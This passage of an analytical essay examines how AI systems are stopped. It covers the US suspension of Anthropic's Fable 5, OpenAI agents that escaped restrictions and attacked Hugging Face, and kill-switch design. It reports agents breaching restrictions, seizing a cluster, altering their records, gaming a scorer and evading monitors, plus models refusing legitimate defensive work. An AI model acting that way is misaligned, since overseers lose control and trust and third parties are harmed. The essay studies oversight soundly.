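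The shutdown also went further than the order itself because the government used export controls, which restrict who may receive a product. Anthropic couldn't apply a rule based on nationality, so Americans lost access too. Such a rule was poorly suited to the danger, because an American could have misused the bypass as easily as a foreigner. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process for doing so.

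The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, the government lifted them for both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. 9to5Mac reports the terms, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out in a letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on procedures for future releases, and report malicious activity. It had also added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique the Amazon researchers had used.

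People who want decentralised AI have long worried that users can lose a model overnight through no fault of their own, and the episode confirmed this. Some governments share the worry. According to am.ee, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said the suspension had affected customers in Britain and raised the issue of technological sovereignty. He pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. National chips would let the British government switch off a model itself, but they would not make the model hard to stop, and a British user could still lose access overnight. An open-weight model on the user's own machine would protect against that, even if a single company had trained it.

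### Eight days to notice the Hugging Face attack

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 should have been even easier to stop than Fable 5. They never left OpenAI's machines, no customer was using them, and, according to Hyperdimensional, they didn't try to copy their weights or find other computers to run on. The table lists what the agents did and how people responded, based mainly on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

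| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet, against OpenAI's restrictions | One OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and ended it |
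| 13–18 July | Worked their way into OpenAI's own networks | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on the 16th without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–21 July | Took control of a research cluster on the 19th | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the tests on the 19th, linked its agents to the attack on the 20th, and said so publicly on the 21st |

OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alert. The first step, noticing the problem, took nearly all of the eight days between the first breach of Hugging Face and that response. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

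Hugging Face noticed much sooner, but it had authority only over its own systems. OpenAI could have stopped the agents completely but did not know it needed to.

The same split existed inside OpenAI. In late May, over six weeks before the attack, a team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages or understand what they meant, so they repaired the damaged service and let the tests continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signs should have led to an earlier response. It did not act on the team's information until more than seven weeks after the team had seen the activity.

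OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may overstate the software's ability, because OpenAI tuned its monitors to this kind of behaviour while reviewing the incident. They might do worse on new kinds of misbehaviour.

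OpenAI was even slower with an incident involving a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. The access took place on 18 June and OpenAI learned of it in August. It told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access and at least ten days after learning of it. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

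### Does capability make trouble harder to notice?

OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Training generally makes a model more capable, so capability and the behaviour that people needed to notice probably increased together. But one run can't establish that greater capability caused the behaviour. OpenAI suspects the cause was more specific. It had trained agents to work in teams, and they carried the habit into tasks they were supposed to do alone.

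More capable agents may also be better at hiding what they do. Forlini reports that some of the agents altered the records of their actions. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the incident at OpenAI's request, concluded that the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer. The agents don't seem to have been worried about being shut down. Still, records are less useful for monitoring an agent if the agent can alter them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* mentions OpenAI research from 2025 in which a model that knew it was being monitored could learn to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning.

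Capable models also help the people who are watching. Hugging Face used one to analyse the records of the attack by models that one company controlled. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Fable 5 and an older Anthropic model both refused the task because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the model helped people stop the attack. GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model, so no company could withdraw it.

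### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company then let this work resume one job at a time, after checking each. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, partly because the company thought its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

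OpenAI has not said how much this costs, only that it involves "significant cost and delays to frontier research". The only specific figure is for the new monitoring, which adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers. A company that monitored everything this way could do only about five-sixths as much work with its models on the same number of chips.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning and its own internal use of its frontier models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found, improved its monitoring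 and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred.

Outsiders have not confirmed that the repairs worked. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research said that a review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not checked this.

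These pauses are evidence that a leading developer will sometimes stop valuable work without being ordered to. Dahlgren expects companies to resist stopping because they would lose profit, reputation and market share, but OpenAI accepted delays while its rivals kept going, a contrast PYMNTS draws in the title *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. More than 1,000 people in technology signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown, which would spread the losses across all competitors.

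But the pauses covered training and internal research, and customers kept the products they already had. OpenAI also locked away the weights of the model that led the July attack, but it lost fairly little by doing so because it had never planned to release that model. It would have lost much more by withdrawing ChatGPT.

### What dependence does to the decision

Dependence is one of the properties on Sourbut's list, and its effect on the decision to stop a system is easy to put in numbers. Suppose that stopping a system costs *C*, that leaving it on causes harm *H* if the danger is real, and that *p* is the probability that it is real. Stopping is worthwhile on average when

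*p* > *C* ÷ *H*

If stopping a system costs $1 million and the harm would be $100 million, it makes sense to stop it when the chance of harm is above 1%. If the system becomes so widely used that stopping it costs $20 million, the threshold rises to 20%, so some warnings that would once have justified stopping it no longer do.

But wider use can also increase the harm from a fault. If a fault in the widely used system would do $2 billion of damage, the threshold for stopping it falls back to 1%. Dependence therefore makes a careful owner less willing to stop a system only if it raises the cost of stopping by a larger percentage than the harm from carrying on.

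Owners may also count only the harm that falls on them. If a company expects to pay for only a tenth of the original $100 million, its threshold for switching the system off rises from 1% to 10%. When a government orders a company to withdraw a product, the company and its customers bear most of the cost, so the government's threshold may be lower. That may help explain why the US government suspended Fable 5 on evidence that Anthropic considered far too weak.

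Fable 5 is the only one of these cases that involved withdrawing a product from the public, so it is the best available test of whether dependence on a system makes it harder to switch off. Anthropic objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but the government went ahead. On its face, this is evidence against the idea that wide use protects a system.

This was an easy test, though, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days, too short a time for many people to have built their work around it. Customers could also switch to Opus 4.8, which was only slightly older and had been good enough for them the week before. Ordering Anthropic to withdraw all its models would have been a much harder decision. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, and no government has tried to apply it that widely.

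It is also hard to tell why the suspension ended when it did. Lost business and customer complaints may have sped up the negotiations, or the new classifier may have been enough to satisfy the government. Users notice much smaller losses than a suspension. According to *Fable's return and fallout*, some complained within days of the model's return that it performed worse than before.

Governments can avoid part of the problem by acting before a model reaches the public. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Stopping a model at this stage is less disruptive because nobody loses a tool they rely on, but people have also had less chance to discover what is wrong with it.

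Another kind of dependence could be more serious, because it affects the people who would switch the system off. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. OpenAI's monitoring already passes suspicious activity to automated investigators. If the model doing this work developed a fault, switching it off would leave the company with fewer defences when it needed them. The company would need a second, different model in reserve, or enough people who could still do the work.

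### Switches that do not wait for a decision

Most of the delay in July came before anyone tried to stop anything, so some of the most useful changes would shorten the steps before that point. OpenAI now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a sign of trouble. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI has also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

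Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a pause. In May and early July, the tests continued because nobody with authority had concluded that they were dangerous. If the rule works as intended, the pause comes within about an hour of a sign of trouble. That would have made a difference in July, when hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours of one of them finding a way to get at Hugging Face's data. However, the hour begins only when a monitor detects something.

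OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision. Whether people will tolerate an automatic switch depends on how much it turns off. For example, a company might run 10,000 agent tasks a day, one of them dangerous, with a monitor that always catches the dangerous task but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless ones. The monitor would raise about 11 alarms a day, ten of them false. The company would hardly notice losing ten harmless tasks a day if each alarm stopped a single task, but it would probably disconnect the switch within a week if each alarm stopped a whole data centre.

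The settlement over Fable 5 replaced a very broad switch with a narrow one of this kind. The new classifier stops a single request and passes it to Opus 4.8, while other requests continue as normal. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but also stops more harmless programming requests than before. Narrow switches are much less disruptive, but they only catch problems that somebody has anticipated.

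Others would put the switch in the chip, so that its designer or a government could disable it remotely. Even if that technology were mature, it would not have helped much in the 2026 cases. Anthropic obeyed its order within a day, and OpenAI began stopping its agents as soon as it knew about them, so nobody needed to overrule the owner of the machines. Such a switch would help against an owner who refuses to act, or against someone running stolen weights, if the authorities knew which chips to disable.

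One way round that last condition is to make chips stop by default. Suppose each chip worked only while it held a current permission, which its designer renewed every 30 days. The authorities could then stop a chip without reaching it, by declining to renew its permission. But a permission picked at random would have 15 days left on average, almost twice as long as OpenAI took to notice the attack on Hugging Face. Renewing permissions daily would cut the average wait to 12 hours, but if the renewal service failed for a day, every chip that relied on it would stop, including those running hospitals' software and monitoring software for other AI systems.
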